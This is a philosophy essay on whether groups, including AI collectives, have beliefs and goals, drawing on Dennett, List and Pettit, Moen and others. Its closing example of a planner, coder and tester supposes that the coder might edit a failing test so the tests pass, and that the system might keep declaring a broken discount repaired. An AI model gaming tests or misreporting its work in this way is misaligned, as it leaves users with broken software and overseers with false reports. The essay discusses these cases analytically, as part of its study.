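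How a question describes the group may matter too. *The paradox of group mind* suggests that people see little mind in "a group of people" but more in "people in a group", perhaps as much as in an individual.

### Robots and AI agents

Very little research, even from 2025 and 2026, examines how people ascribe intentions to groups of robots or AI agents. Earlier experiments mostly concern single machines. Scientific American's *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?* describes a study by Huebner in which people considered a robot that acted exactly like a human. They were willing to say that it believed triangles have three sides, but not that it felt happy when it got what it wanted, which is much the same divide between belief and feeling as for companies.

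In Waytz and Young's last experiment, which comes closer to a swarm, 25 people watched two 44-second animations of fish. In one, fish of the same size moved together, and in the other, fish of different sizes moved without coordination. On average, people rated the coordinated group 4.72 for group mind and the uncoordinated one 3.36. They rated the mind of the average fish 2.52 in the coordinated group and 5.16 in the uncoordinated one. Unlike with the student clubs, people saw more mind in the close-knit group than in its members.

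*Lost in the crowd* (2013) reports a related effect on how much mind people see in individual members of close-knit groups. The effect occurred for both human and nonhuman targets, and it depended on people seeing the target as part of such a group, not merely knowing that it belonged to one. If people judge AI collectives the same way, they may see a single mind in drones that fly in formation and miss a common goal among software agents that exchange files. Either impression could be wrong. Fish can move together because each follows its neighbours, so an observer would still need to test the group as she tested the tidying robot.

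### Could the ordinary practice be mistaken?

Even if people literally mean that companies have beliefs, they may be wrong, as people were when they believed that the sun circled the earth. Michael and Szigeti accept this, but they argue that philosophers who reject group agency must then explain why ordinary thinking is mistaken. One possible explanation is that people apply their usual way of understanding minds too widely. The brain-imaging results are compatible with this explanation, since participants could think about the beliefs of George Hailwood, an invented character, without supposing that he existed.

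The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons to take these ascriptions seriously. First, we hold tobacco companies responsible for what they do, which seems to presuppose that they really have intentions. But the *Bank of New England* case shows that a court can ascribe knowledge to a company to set a standard for it. Second, ascribing beliefs and goals to groups helps us explain and predict what they do, which is some evidence that the ascriptions are not simply false. Tollefsen likewise argued in 2002 that social scientists have good reason to accept explanations that cite a group's own attitudes. The Encyclopedia concedes that explanatory success is not proof, because false theories can also be successful. For example, astronomers who put the earth at the centre of the universe predicted the positions of the planets fairly well for centuries.

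Successful predictions are stronger evidence that groups have beliefs if interpretivism is true, because nobody then has to infer a hidden state from them. But interpretivists need evidence that the predictions are reliable, and these experiments mostly measure what people are willing to say. Participants' predictions about whether United Food would recall its asparagus could not be right or wrong, because the company did not exist. In a more direct test, some people would predict a real company's decisions from its aims, others would predict them from what they know about its executives, and researchers would compare both sets of predictions with what the company did.

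## Does this test make almost everything an agent?

A critic of interpretivism could deny that a company is an agent even if the company's aims predicted its decisions better than facts about its executives did. Attributing beliefs and goals also helps us predict the behaviour of things that nobody considers agents, so the critic could object that interpretivism overgenerates, meaning that it counts too many things as agents.

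The test seems to make almost everything an agent, partly because an interpreter can fit beliefs and goals to any behaviour after observing it. Anything can even be formally described as a perfectly rational agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Interpretivists can respond by making the test stricter, but some things would pass even a very strict test and still seem to have no beliefs. This objection matters particularly for groups, because saying that Ford has beliefs tells us little if it has them only in the sense that a piece of furniture does.

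### The awkward cases

Dennett himself suggested that the lectern in his lecture room might believe that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and want above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. He also mentioned a thermostat, which turns off the boiler as soon as it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough.

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke (1983) offered a stranger example against Dennett's theory. He imagined a Martian marionette, a human body with no brain whose nerves respond to radio signals from a computer on Mars. The computer calculates every movement so well that the body behaves like an ordinary person, and we can predict it just as reliably from the intentional stance. Yet the body seems to be only a puppet.

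Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies in a stored list, which has a sensible reply for every way the conversation could have gone so far. If a person could choose among only a thousand sentences at each turn, the list would need about 10³⁰ replies for the tenth turn alone. Someone typing to the machine would take it for an intelligent partner, although it only looks up replies.

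The last case is humanity, which is a real group. We can roughly predict what it will do by ascribing to it the intention to warm the planet, because humanity keeps burning coal and oil. But hardly anyone would say that humanity is an agent with that intention.

### What does the ascription add?

Dennett responds to the lectern example by asking what ascribing beliefs and goals lets us predict that we could not predict otherwise. There is no such predictive gain for the lectern, because everyone already knew that it would stay where it was, and the interpreter chose its beliefs and desires to fit. Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, adds that a single correct prediction counts for very little. The lectern supports only one, whereas we can make as many new predictions about people as we like by asking what it would be rational for them to do, and most of these come true.

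Lightning is harder to dismiss, because Dennett learned something from hearing it described as an agent. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into a worse one, so the way to protect an underground water pump is to make a better path more obvious. A physicist could have taught him the same thing without mentioning what lightning wants. Similarly, a householder may find it useful to think about what her thermostat believes, while a heating engineer doesn't need to because he understands the mechanism. If a thing counted as a believer because treating it as one improved predictions, the thermostat would have beliefs for the householder but not for the engineer.

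Dennett considers that result intolerable because he thinks the success of the stance is an objective matter. But gain, unlike success, is always relative to some other method, so an interpretivist who relies on gain has to specify which method she is comparing with the intentional stance.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a comparison that depends less on the observer's skill. Its "unity condition" allows talk of beliefs and goals only when such talk brings together episodes that otherwise have little in common. For example, a hungry cat might climb a fence, wait by a door and knock over a bin, and it is hard to connect these movements without mentioning food. A simple thermostat does everything through one mechanism, such as a metal strip that bends as it cools and closes a circuit. Describing that mechanism already unifies the thermostat's behaviour, so talk of belief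 adds nothing. The same is true of lightning, which the laws of electricity already explain in a unified way. The condition therefore rules out the thermostat as an agent, but it also implies that the cat would lose its beliefs if someone found an equally simple mechanism behind everything it does, even though its behaviour had not changed.

Dennett would rather keep the thermostat as an extreme case. He grants it about half a dozen beliefs but argues that they have little content. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and an engineer could connect the same device to a water tank or a train, where it would control the water level or the speed. At most it "believes" that something or other is too high or too low. If the engineer then gives it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel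 from the cheapest reliable dealer, each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do. Eventually we can hardly imagine it doing anything except controlling a room's heating, and Dennett is then happy to say that it has beliefs about heat.

On this view there is no sharp line between thermostats and agents, which seems tolerable for organisations. A committee that only approves or rejects expense claims above a fixed limit is close to a thermostat, while Ford is far from one. But treating agency as a matter of degree doesn't rule out the marionette or the look-up machine, because the intentional stance yields as many new predictions about them as about a person.

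### Consistency and speech

List and Pettit's standards of rationality work best against the warming example. An agent that intended to warm the planet would not close coal plants, and people do close them. The interpreter could try to save the ascription by saying that humanity wants cheap energy and not too much warming, which fits both building coal plants and closing them. We could decide between the two ascriptions by considering what would happen if engineers invented a source of energy that was both cleaner and cheaper than coal. An agent that wanted a warmer planet would reject it, or adopt it and look for some other way to warm the planet. People would presumably just buy it, because they wanted energy and the warming was a side effect.

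But real organisations are inconsistent too. A government may subsidise coal mines through one ministry and solar panels through another. If any such conflict disqualified a group, few group agents would be left, and if some conflict is acceptable, someone has to decide how much. Very simple systems such as the lectern and the thermostat, meanwhile, are always consistent, and how rationally the marionette behaves depends on its computer.

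Tollefsen also draws on Davidson's requirement that an agent must produce language that we can interpret. This excludes the lectern, the thermostat and humanity, which makes no statements as a body. It also excludes Dennett's mouse, as well as List and Pettit's tidying robot. The marionette and the look-up machine still pass, because both talk.

### Can common sense set the limits?

Bruno Mölder (2010), another defender of interpretivism, accepts that predictive success is not enough. He points out that folk psychology, our everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires, has never applied to everything. Part of that practice is treating people, but not tables or lecterns, as having beliefs. He argues that the practice also excludes bodies with empty heads, so the marionette is not a counterexample.

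This neatly excludes the marionette, but only once we know what is in its head. It helps much less with groups. Humanity consists of people with ordinary heads, so nothing inside them would exclude it. In everyday talk, people also ascribe mental states to more groups than philosophers would like. They ascribe intentions to company boards, as Michael and Szigeti found, and they say that the market is nervous. For AI collectives, there is hardly any settled way of talking to consult. If people are unsure whether a swarm of software agents has goals, telling them to follow common sense will not help them decide.

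### Who is being intelligent?

Dennett partly defends the look-up machine's conversation. He argues that looking up an answer is not a sign of stupidity, since a ship's navigator finds his position from tables in which somebody else has already done the trigonometry. Similarly, if Oscar Wilde had lain awake at night polishing replies to remarks that someone might one day make, they would still be his jokes. A list of good replies could only come from intelligent work, and it matters little whether someone did that work during the conversation or years before. Anyone who found the list might wonder who the intelligent agent was, but could not doubt that there was one.

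That is a good answer to the complaint that interpretivism attributes intelligence where there is none. But accepting it means we can no longer tell from the machine's behaviour where the agent is, because the conversation may be evidence about the beliefs of the people who wrote the list.

Dennett also has little patience with such cases. He compares belief to magnetism. Scientists first classified magnets by their ability to attract iron, and later discovered the inner alignment that explains it. If a physicist found something that attracted iron without that alignment, explaining it would matter far more to her than deciding what to call it. Similarly, we identify believers by their behaviour and then look for the inner structure that explains it. Dennett accepts that there must be some structure, because something inside has to change when beliefs change, and a head full of sawdust could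 not sustain them. He thinks that, in the real world, nothing without such a structure will ever behave like a believer.

He may be right about bodies and brains, but anyone can write a program that follows a fixed list or takes all its orders from somewhere else. Building an AI collective as a puppet is an ordinary engineering choice, so interpretivists cannot dismiss the puppet as a fantasy.

### Pettit's reply

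Pettit requires that the pattern in a system's behaviour hold across changed situations and that it come from the system's own organisation. The observer in his robot example checked the first requirement when she moved the bottles around. The lectern fails it, because if someone carries it into the corridor, it does not return. Humanity fails when cheap clean energy arrives. The thermostat does modestly well. If someone opens a window, the boiler runs for longer. But if someone puts a warm lamp beside the sensor, the room can freeze, because the thermostat has only one way of registering temperature.

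The marionette adapts to new situations as well as anyone does, so only the requirement about organisation can exclude it. The computer that makes its behaviour sensible is on Mars, outside the marionette. The look-up machine contains its list and copes with every remark that its builders foresaw, but nothing in it works out what to say. Whether it passes the test depends on whether a stored list counts as the right sort of organisation.

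| | Predictive gain | Rationality | Language | Folk psychology | Robustness and own organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lectern | removed | stays | removed | removed | removed |
| Thermostat | stays, barely | stays | removed | unclear | stays, barely |
| Marionette | stays | stays | stays | removed | removed |
| Look-up machine | stays | stays | stays | unclear | unclear |
| Humanity | stays | removed | removed | stays | removed |

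The robustness requirement in Pettit's reply is still interpretivist, because it concerns what a system would do in other circumstances, and Tollefsen describes beliefs and goals as dispositions of a whole system. It is less clear that the requirement about organisation is. List and Pettit say that a system's make-up is only indirect evidence of how it will perform, and that its performance should settle what we ascribe to it. On that view, the radio link matters as evidence that the body will collapse when the signal fails. But a person would also collapse if a surgeon removed her brain. The loss of signal counts against the marionette only because we have drawn its boundary at the skin, and if we count the computer as part of the system, the system passes the test.

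Pettit's requirement could also mean that a system with the wrong organisation is not an agent, however it would behave. This stronger reading always excludes the marionette, but it abandons the interpretivist principle, because two systems with exactly the same dispositions could then differ in whether they have beliefs. A reasonable compromise is to use behaviour to work out which beliefs and goals are present, and organisation to work out whose they are. A strict interpretivist could not accept this, since she thinks behaviour is enough to answer both questions. But without some such addition, it is hard to see how she could tell a group with its own goals from one that somebody else is operating.

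### Four pieces of software

A load balancer is a program that spreads incoming requests over several servers so that none is overloaded. An engineer may well say that it wants to keep the servers equally busy and thinks the third one is free. If a server fails, the program sends the work elsewhere, so its behaviour is fairly robust. But suppose it simply sends each request to the server with the fewest open connections. Anyone who knows this rule can predict everything the program does, so ascribing beliefs and desires to it adds nothing, as with the thermostat.

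A set of bots might bid for advertising space, each for a different client. If prices rise all afternoon, an onlooker might say that the bots want to drive them up. Yet each bot is trying to buy as cheaply as it can, which conflicts with that goal. The onlooker can test her idea by removing the two highest bidders. If the group wanted high prices, the other bots would bid more to keep prices up. If each bot is only buying for its client, the price will probably fall, and the bots are an aggregate, like the traders in the bond market. The onlooker would have a much better case if the remaining bots kept prices up even when this harmed their own clients.

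Requiring a group to have language achieves little when every component already talks. Suppose that fifty agents built on language models exchange messages about a research problem. Their transcripts are full of interpretable sentences, many of which begin with "we", but these are not yet statements by the network. Tollefsen's requirement excluded humanity on the same grounds, because nothing said by its billions of members was a statement by humanity. The network's operator could meet the requirement in a few minutes by telling one agent to summarise the discussion and publish the result as the network's view, even if the other forty-nine agents ignored everything it published. A more useful requirement is conversability, which includes being held to what one says.

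Finally, a swarm in which one script controls every agent can look more unified from outside than any company. If the script is a fixed list of moves, an observer can expose it by changing the situation, because the agents will carry on as before, like the machine with the swinging arm. If the script adjusts its orders to the situation, the swarm may pass every behavioural test. It is then sensible to ascribe the goal to the script and the swarm together, or to the person who wrote the script, because the individual agents contribute as little to the goal as the marionette's arms and legs do.

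### Groups that are nearly agents

Roelofs, in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, argues that some groups fall between group agents and mere aggregates, because we can properly explain what they do by beliefs and desires although they are not agents.

On this account, people jointly want something when all or most of them want it and they are in a position to act on it together. Roelofs calls the conditions that put them in this position "corporality", and identifies them by looking at how groups fail. Five friends may all wish they were at the bar together, but stay at home because none of them knows that the others feel the same. Two people who want to meet may be unable to agree on a place. Or everyone may want a result but hope that others will do the work. Corporality therefore requires that people know what the others want, can coordinate their plans, and have enough incentive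 to do their part. It need not be rare, since a village of a hundred people who talk regularly and care about one another may have a good deal of it.

Roelofs calls a group quasi-agential when it has a high degree of corporality and its members agree about a lot. If the villagers want a safe river crossing and think that repairing the bridge will provide one, we can expect them to repair it. We could in principle explain the repair through each villager's beliefs about what the others believe and want, but that explanation would be hopelessly complicated, and the shared desire captures what matters.

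The village still falls short of agency in two ways. It has no view on any question that divides the villagers, and nothing ensures that the views they share are consistent. Reducing either problem makes the other worse. If we count only unanimous views as the village's beliefs, it will have few. Counting majority views gives it more, but the discursive dilemma returns and some of those beliefs may contradict each other.

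An interpretivist cannot adopt this middle position, because on her principle a village whose behaviour is reliably predictable from its beliefs and goals is an agent. She could say that the village is predictable only on the few subjects its members agree about, and so is an agent to a small degree. Her disagreement with Roelofs would then be largely about words. But Roelofs's account does suggest looking at what happens when the members disagree.

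This is easy to try on an AI collective. The fifty chatting agents may all be copies of one model, with the same instructions and access to each other's messages. They would then agree about a great deal, coordinate easily and have few private interests, so their operator could predict much of what they do from their shared aims. To find out whether the network is more than a village, she could give half of the agents a report that contradicts the one the other half have read. If each half acts on its own report, the network has no view on the matter. If the agents have a way to settle which report the network accepts, and all fifty then act on that report, she has better reason to treat the network as an agent.

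## Do we need the group's goals once we know the members' goals?

An observer who predicts that Ford will discount its large cars when gas prices rise may only be predicting what Ford's executives will do. If so, she could stop ascribing beliefs and goals to the company and lose nothing. A critic can accept that her predictions succeed and that she reaches them from the intentional stance, but still argue that she should ascribe the beliefs to the executives rather than the company.

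### Whose behaviour is the observer predicting?

Someone following a car can predict that it will stop at a red light, move off when the light turns green, and slow down in heavy traffic. Nobody concludes from this that the car has beliefs, because we are really predicting the driver who controls it. More generally, according to the Target Challenge, if we reliably predict what a system does but a distinct system is causally responsible for its behaviour, then we are interpreting the system in control, and at most indirectly the one it controls. Ford's executives set its prices, and senior officers decide when the Navy fires, so on this view we are interpreting the executives and officers, and at most indirectly Ford and the Navy.

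Tollefsen's argument depends on the premise that we can interpret groups. Her two examples do not support that premise if they fit equally well with the view that we are interpreting the executives, so a critic does not have to prove that view correct.

The condition depends heavily on the word "distinct". A driver can get out of the car and walk away, but Ford's executives are part of Ford. A person's behaviour depends on her brain, which is part of her, but we don't infer that we only ever interpret brains. The critic can answer that executives have beliefs to interpret and neurons don't. That is true, but it turns the condition into a rule that we should ascribe beliefs only to the smallest things that have them. Interpretivism doesn't require this rule, because an agent might have other agents as parts if we can predict behaviour well by ascribing beliefs to the whole and also by ascribing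 them to the parts.

Defenders of group agency may look for cases in which a group does what none of its members thinks it should do. Suppose every officer on a ship thinks it would be a mistake to fire, but the rules of engagement require it, and the ship fires. The critic replies that the officers also believe they should follow the Navy's rules, and that they act on that belief. That seems right, but predicting the officers then requires reading the same rulebook as predicting the Navy. The case does not show that the Navy has beliefs, because a rulebook has none. Still, a useful model of the officers will contain much of what the defender puts into her model of the Navy.

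Some groups, such as a housing co-operative that decides everything by consensus, have no leader. The critic argues that if we know little about what the members want, we cannot predict what the co-operative will do, and if we know a lot, we may just be predicting the members. The first claim seems too hasty. An outsider who knows that the co-operative has refused every developer for twenty years could reasonably expect it to refuse the next one, even with no idea who lives there now.

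### Does the group ascription add anything?

According to the Predictive Power Challenge, an observer can take the intentional stance towards Ford itself, but doing so doesn't improve the observer's predictions. To predict the discount, the argument goes, we have to assume that Ford's executives want profits and think that expensive gas will put buyers off, and these assumptions are already enough to predict it. Ascribing the same belief and goal to Ford tells us nothing new, so the stance is no more useful for Ford than for the lectern.

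Historians and philosophers of science have had a dispute of this kind. Margaret Gilbert suggested in 2000 that scientific communities have beliefs of their own, which would explain why a field is stable, which lines of inquiry it neglects, and who is likely to challenge its conventions. Melinda Fagan replied in 2011 that the beliefs of individual scientists explain the same things. Her reply is persuasive for scientific fields, but these fields have no procedure for making decisions, so they are more like Roelofs's village than like Ford.

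Whether we need Ford's goals also depends on what we need them for. They are dispensable in principle if someone who knew everything about Ford's members and how they interact could predict everything Ford does. They are dispensable in practice if a real observer, with limited time and information, would predict just as well without them. They are dispensable for explaining robustness if we can use facts about Ford's present members to explain why the outcome would have been the same with other people in their jobs.

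The Predictive Power Challenge makes a good case that group goals are dispensable in principle. List and Pettit could accept this, since they think a group consists only of its members, organised in a certain way. But the challenge does not show that group goals are dispensable in practice, because it assumes the observer starts with the members. Tollefsen's observer, who has never met a Ford executive, predicts what Ford will do from the company's situation and could only guess afterwards what the executives are thinking. She does assume that the executives will serve the company's aims, much as someone predicting a friend's behaviour assumes that his brain is working.

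### A lie that changes the group's belief

Moen goes further, arguing that the group-level prediction is often wrong as well as superfluous. The carmaker's committee can illustrate this. If its members hold the same opinions as before and vote honestly on p (gas will stay expensive) and q (a discount would clear the unsold cars), the premise-based procedure leads it to offer the discount, which B and C both oppose. B, who believes only p, can prevent this by voting against p.

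| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| B | accepts, but votes against | rejects | rejects |
| C | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Committee | rejects | accepts | rejects |

The committee now rejects p by two votes to one, although two of its three members privately believe it. If gas does stay expensive, the committee has a false belief about something that most of its members got right. An observer who follows Dennett's rule for ascribing beliefs will wrongly expect the committee to accept p and offer the discount. Someone who knows what B wants and how the procedure works can predict that B will lie.

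C could also block the discount, by voting against q. If B and C care only about stopping it, lying can help either of them and never hurts, so they might both lie. The committee would then reject both p and q, even though a majority believes each. But if B and C both slightly prefer honesty, each would rather the other lied. From their aims we can then predict that there will probably be no discount, but not which premise the committee will reject.

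Moen's own example is a political party whose three members all believe that greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them oppose policies to cut emissions, so they vote to deny the science, and the party rejects a truth that every member believes. This is more striking than the committee's mistake, but unlike B's lie in the carmaker's committee, the two members' lie doesn't change the decision. They also reject the claim that the party should support cuts if emissions cause warming, so the party would have rejected the policies even if they had voted honestly. Moen suggests that lying may still be worthwhile as an easy precaution, in case other members change their minds or lie.

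Members may also mislead a group without caring much about the outcome. List and Pettit describe a vote in which everyone believes p, everyone expects the others to vote against it, and everyone slightly prefers to go along with the rest. Nobody expects to cast the deciding vote, so they all vote against p.

Moen concludes that a group with such members fails the attitude-to-fact standards, which require its beliefs to be true as far as possible. We then cannot make sense of its judgements from the intentional stance and have to look at the members instead. By the interpretivist's own principle, the group is therefore not an agent. Moen calls looking at the members taking the physical stance towards the group, but an observer trying to understand B's motives is still taking the intentional stance, towards B.

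An interpretivist could reply that the committee may not believe what it voted for. Suppose that the carmaker votes against p but keeps shifting its factories to small cars, as if gas will stay expensive. It is then best interpreted as believing p, just as Brown and Williamson knew that cigarettes were addictive while denying it. Moen sees no good reason to think that a group's judgement is insincere in this way, but the group's later behaviour could provide one. If the carmaker instead acts on the vote and builds more large cars, it has a false belief, and that belief will help an observer predict what it does next.

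People form convenient beliefs too. Moen considers a woman named Linda who ignores the evidence for global warming because she wants to keep consuming as she does. He argues that no smaller agents inside Linda are lying to get their way, so groups face a source of error that individuals do not. But an interpretivist cares more about how often errors occur than where they come from, and Moen's argument is theoretical, so he doesn't estimate how often members lie. He claims only that the intentional stance is less reliable for groups than for individuals, and accepts that it sometimes works for both.

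Another of his cases seems to support the other side. Suppose the carmaker lets its economists decide whether it accepts p, and its sales staff decide whether it accepts "if p, we should offer a discount". Each team accepts its own claim and rejects the other team's. The company therefore accepts both claims and concludes that it should offer the discount, although everyone on the two teams thinks it should not. Moen regards this as a failure of group agency, because we would expect competent members who all agree to be right. But an observer who had read the company's two judgements and assumed it was consistent would correctly predict the discount, while one who had only asked the staff about the discount would not.

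### Can a group keep its members honest?

List and Pettit anticipated dishonest voting and looked for procedures that are "incentive compatible" with truthfulness, meaning that no member can get a result she prefers by misreporting what she thinks. A procedure has this property if the group's view on each proposition depends only on the members' votes on that proposition, and if extra votes for a proposition never cause the group to reject it.

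The premise-based procedure fails the first condition because the decision about the discount depends on votes about gas, and B exploits this. But when propositions are connected, the only procedures that reliably meet both conditions either make one member a dictator or allow the group to overrule a unanimous vote.

The alternative is to change what the members care about. If B mainly wanted the committee to be right about gas prices, he would have no reason to lie about them. List and Pettit suggest that members might come to vote this way if they valued one another's esteem and could earn it by thinking as members of the group, though they admit that this is hard to achieve. Moen objects that group agency would then depend on an idealisation, whereas the intentional stance is supposed to help us predict real groups. This is a fair objection to a theory that simply assumes honest members,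 but some real groups may have members who are honest enough. For example, B would probably find it harder to lie on a committee that has to publish its forecasts and defend them a year later than on one that votes by secret ballot.

### What would the Martians miss?

Nozick's Martians can predict everything humans do from the motion of particles, so in principle they don't need to attribute beliefs to humans. Dennett thinks they would still miss something, and he imagines a contest between a Martian and an ordinary person. Both listen to Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. Her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The person predicts that a car will soon stop outside the house and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but he has to calculate every event along the way, including the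 braking that prevents a collision at a junction. The person's success will look like magic to the Martian if he knows nothing about beliefs and desires.

List and Pettit say that moving from a group's members to the group itself is like moving from the physical stance to the intentional stance. Many different combinations of votes, emails and phone calls could put the same discount into effect, just as many different finger movements could place the stockbroker's order. But the comparison is imperfect, because the Martian sees only particles, whereas someone who rejects group agency still ascribes beliefs and desires to every employee. She knows what the emails mean, so she can see that any of them would have had the same effect. It is therefore less obvious that she is missing anything.

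Predicting a group's behaviour from its members' goals takes a great deal of work if the group is large. For a committee of three, listing the members' views takes little more effort than listing the committee's. For Ford, a description that mentions a few goals is far shorter than one that covers thousands of employees, and no outsider could collect the information for the longer one anyway. The Martian example therefore gives a real predictor with limited means good reason to keep the goals of a large organisation, but much less reason to keep those of a small committee. We would have to measure how much accuracy the shorter description loses.

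### What if the members changed?

Pettit's best reason for keeping group attitudes is that they can explain why a group would have acted the same way with different members. He and the philosopher Frank Jackson developed a general account of how a fact about a whole can be causally relevant even though its parts produce the effect. One of their examples is a sealed flask of water that cracks when the water boils. A particular molecule started the crack by hitting the glass hard enough, but if it had missed, another would have done the same, because boiling water contains many fast molecules. Identifying the molecule explains how the crack started, but we need to mention the boiling to explain why the flask would have cracked anyway.

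Group attitudes can have the same explanatory role as the boiling. Suppose the carmaker decides to offer a discount and a manager writes to the dealers. If she had been ill, a colleague would have written instead. Pettit requires this kind of internal robustness, in which the same group attitude leads to the same act whichever members realise it. Facts about the manager cannot explain why the letter would have gone out without her. A critic could add facts about her colleague and about everyone who might have replaced him, but these people are all relevant because they would have carried out the company's decision.

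This reasoning does not work for every group belief. If an honest person with the same opinions replaced B, the committee would accept p and offer the discount. The committee's false belief therefore depends on B, and we need his aims to explain it. But once the committee has rejected p, the dealers will keep their prices up whoever passes on the decision. Moen's argument concerns how groups form their attitudes, while Pettit's is strongest on how groups act on them, and both could be right about the same committee. Moen accepts Jackson and Pettit's view that group-level and individual-level explanations can complement each other, but he doubts that the group-level one is informative when members behave strategically.

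The car at the red light also shows that robustness is not enough to establish agency. The car would stop no matter who was driving, because almost any driver wants to avoid a crash. Likewise, Ford might cut its prices no matter who ran it, because any carmaker's executives would do so in that market. To show that Ford's own goals matter, we need behaviour that persists when its executives change and that differs from what other carmakers do in the same circumstances. Suppose Ford kept a loss-making factory open under three successive chief executives while its competitors closed theirs, and no contract or subsidy explained the decision. A lasting commitment by the company would then be a good explanation, whereas facts about the current chief executive would not explain why her predecessors made the same choice.

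### Are group agents fictions?

Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, rejects three ways of denying that group agents are real. The first, held by Quinton, is that talk of a group's agency is metaphorical. The second is that the agency belongs to some other individual or set of individuals, which is the idea behind the Target Challenge. The third is that a theory of the social world doesn't need group agents, a view that both the Predictive Power Challenge and Moen's argument support.

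The philosopher Kendy Hess (2014) defends corporate agency against the complaint that corporations are puppets moved by outside forces. She argues that a suitable corporation acts from its own motives and responds to reasons in its own way. A car does neither, so her argument directly answers the comparison with the car. Someone who thinks the executives supply all the motives will be persuaded only if the corporation's motives can outlast the executives, so evidence like the factory that three chief executives kept open also helps Hess's defence.

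It is harder to show that social theory needs group agents. Roth (2014) points out in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own* that such an argument must start from a theory that is better than its rivals and good enough to overcome the widespread intuition that groups have no minds. An established theory in physics might meet that standard. But social science has many competing theories that mention only individuals, and Roth notes that Pettit does not say exactly which theory he is relying on.

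Roth finds a different argument in Pettit's work, one that starts from the members' position. A political party that keeps adopting inconsistent policies cannot achieve much, so the people who run it have to keep its judgements consistent, whether or not a social scientist would ever need to mention the party's mind. Collective rationality is then a practical necessity for the people taking part. But Roth argues that anyone who relies on this argument must explain why it is rational for each individual to go along with what collective rationality requires. B has no reason to do so if all he wants is to stop the discount, and an observer who wants to predict the committee will need to know about him.

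## Is it enough to know how an AI collective was built?

An observer of the carmaker's committee has to work out what B wants, because nobody designed B. Somebody wrote the committee's voting rules, but much of the company around it grew out of habits and old compromises that no document fully describes. Engineers wrote the code that connects the agents in an AI collective, and usually the prompts that give each agent its role. An observer with access can read all of this, and might then predict the collective from the design stance, without ascribing beliefs or goals to it.

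### A planner, a coder and a tester

Suppose an online shop uses three AI agents, a planner, a coder and a tester, to repair its software, and a customer reports that the shop has applied a discount code twice. The planner reads the report and writes a plan, the coder edits the program, and the tester runs a set of tests on it. If a test fails, the coder tries again. After five failed attempts, the system stops and alerts an engineer. The coder can edit any file in the project, including the tests. The tester can't edit anything, and no agent can publish the repaired program.

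The order of the agents, the limit of five and the permissions are ordinary code, and anyone who reads it can predict their effects. But the agents are language models, and nobody wrote down how they will respond. Training adjusted billions of numbers inside each model until its responses scored well, and an engineer can't tell from those numbers what the coder will do with a vague plan. An engineer also wrote the prompts, including the instruction to repair the fault without breaking anything else, but whether the coder follows that instruction depends on its training.

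The design stance can perhaps cover the trained part too, but we can't use it alone to predict a particular repair. Altner (2022), in *Group Agency, Constitutivism and Responsibility*, distinguishes a version of the stance that relies on what a designer intended from one that relies on functions acquired in another way, such as through natural selection. The first suits the shop's routing code. The second might suit the models, since training is a little like selection. We would then expect the coder to do whatever its training rewarded, which was presumably writing code that does what the user asked for. To predict a particular repair from that, we have to ask what a competent programmer who wanted the discount to work would do, which more or less means taking the intentional stance.

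The philosopher Ruth Millikan, whom Altner quotes, argues that the intentional stance depends on design. If a creature had come to behave rationally by accident, we would be foolish to expect it to keep doing so. On this view, the observer can expect sensible repairs tomorrow partly because she knows a developer trained the coder to program. She has less reason to expect them in a programming language that rarely appeared in the training data.

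The table shows how she might answer some questions about the shop's system.

| Question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|
| Which agent acts after the coder? | Specification: the tester |
| How many repairs can the coder attempt? | Specification: five |
| Can the system publish a repair? | Specification: no |
| Where will the coder look if the plan names no file? | Goal: wherever someone who wanted to fix the discount would look |
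| What will the coder do if its repair breaks the checkout page? | Goal: try to get both working |
| Will the coder edit a test that keeps failing? | Goal: probably not if it wants to repair the fault, but quite possibly if it only wants the tests to pass |
| Why did no agent respond after noon? | Neither: the servers that run the models had failed |
| Why did the coder submit the same failed repair five times? | Neither, until someone investigates |

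Many practical questions require more than one source of information. Suppose the observer wants to predict whether the system will have repaired the discount by midnight. She needs to learn from the specification that the coder has at most five attempts, and to infer from the coder's goal that it will probably try something different each time.

The last two questions concern breakdowns. The physical stance explains the failed servers, as it does the flooded chess computer. The repeated repair is more puzzling, because every machine may be working. Nobody designed the coder to repeat the repair, and a programmer who wanted to fix the discount would not repeat it. The engineer may have to experiment on the model to find the cause.

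Unlike Ford's observers, she can also copy the whole system, give the copy the same bug report and watch what it does. This is a good way to predict how the system will handle that report, although a language model's responses can vary from one run to the next. But tomorrow's report will describe a different fault. To predict how the system will handle that one from today's trials, she has to describe what the trials had in common, and "it looks for a repair that passes the tests" may be the shortest accurate description.

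### When to change stance

If written rules determine the answer, the design stance is better because the observer doesn't have to assume that anything in the system is rational. She has reason to switch to the intentional stance when the answer depends on how a trained agent responds to what it reads, and when the agent reaches the same result by different routes as circumstances change. If the coder only changed whichever line the error message mentioned, that rule would predict its edits, and attributing a goal to the coder wouldn't improve the prediction, as with the load balancer.

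One wrong prediction is a poor reason to abandon the intentional stance. Altner imagines forgetting a tennis match and planning lunch for the same hour. When his friend rings to remind him, he is surprised and gives up the lunch, which suggests that he cares about consistency despite his lapse. Similarly, if the coder withdraws a repair after learning that the change broke the checkout page, the observer can still ascribe to the coder the goal of a working shop. Altner also suggests looking for something in the environment that selects for rational behaviour, as a competitive market does for companies. The shop's tests do this to some extent, because they reject many bad repairs.

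When mistakes accumulate, it makes sense to return to the design. List and Pettit recommend the design stance for finding the blind spots and obsessions that stop a group from functioning well as an agent. Suppose the shop's system keeps declaring the discount repaired when it is still broken. An engineer might discover that the tester sees only the coder's summary of the customer's report. She probably would not have looked for this fault unless she had expected the system to act as if it wanted the discount to work.

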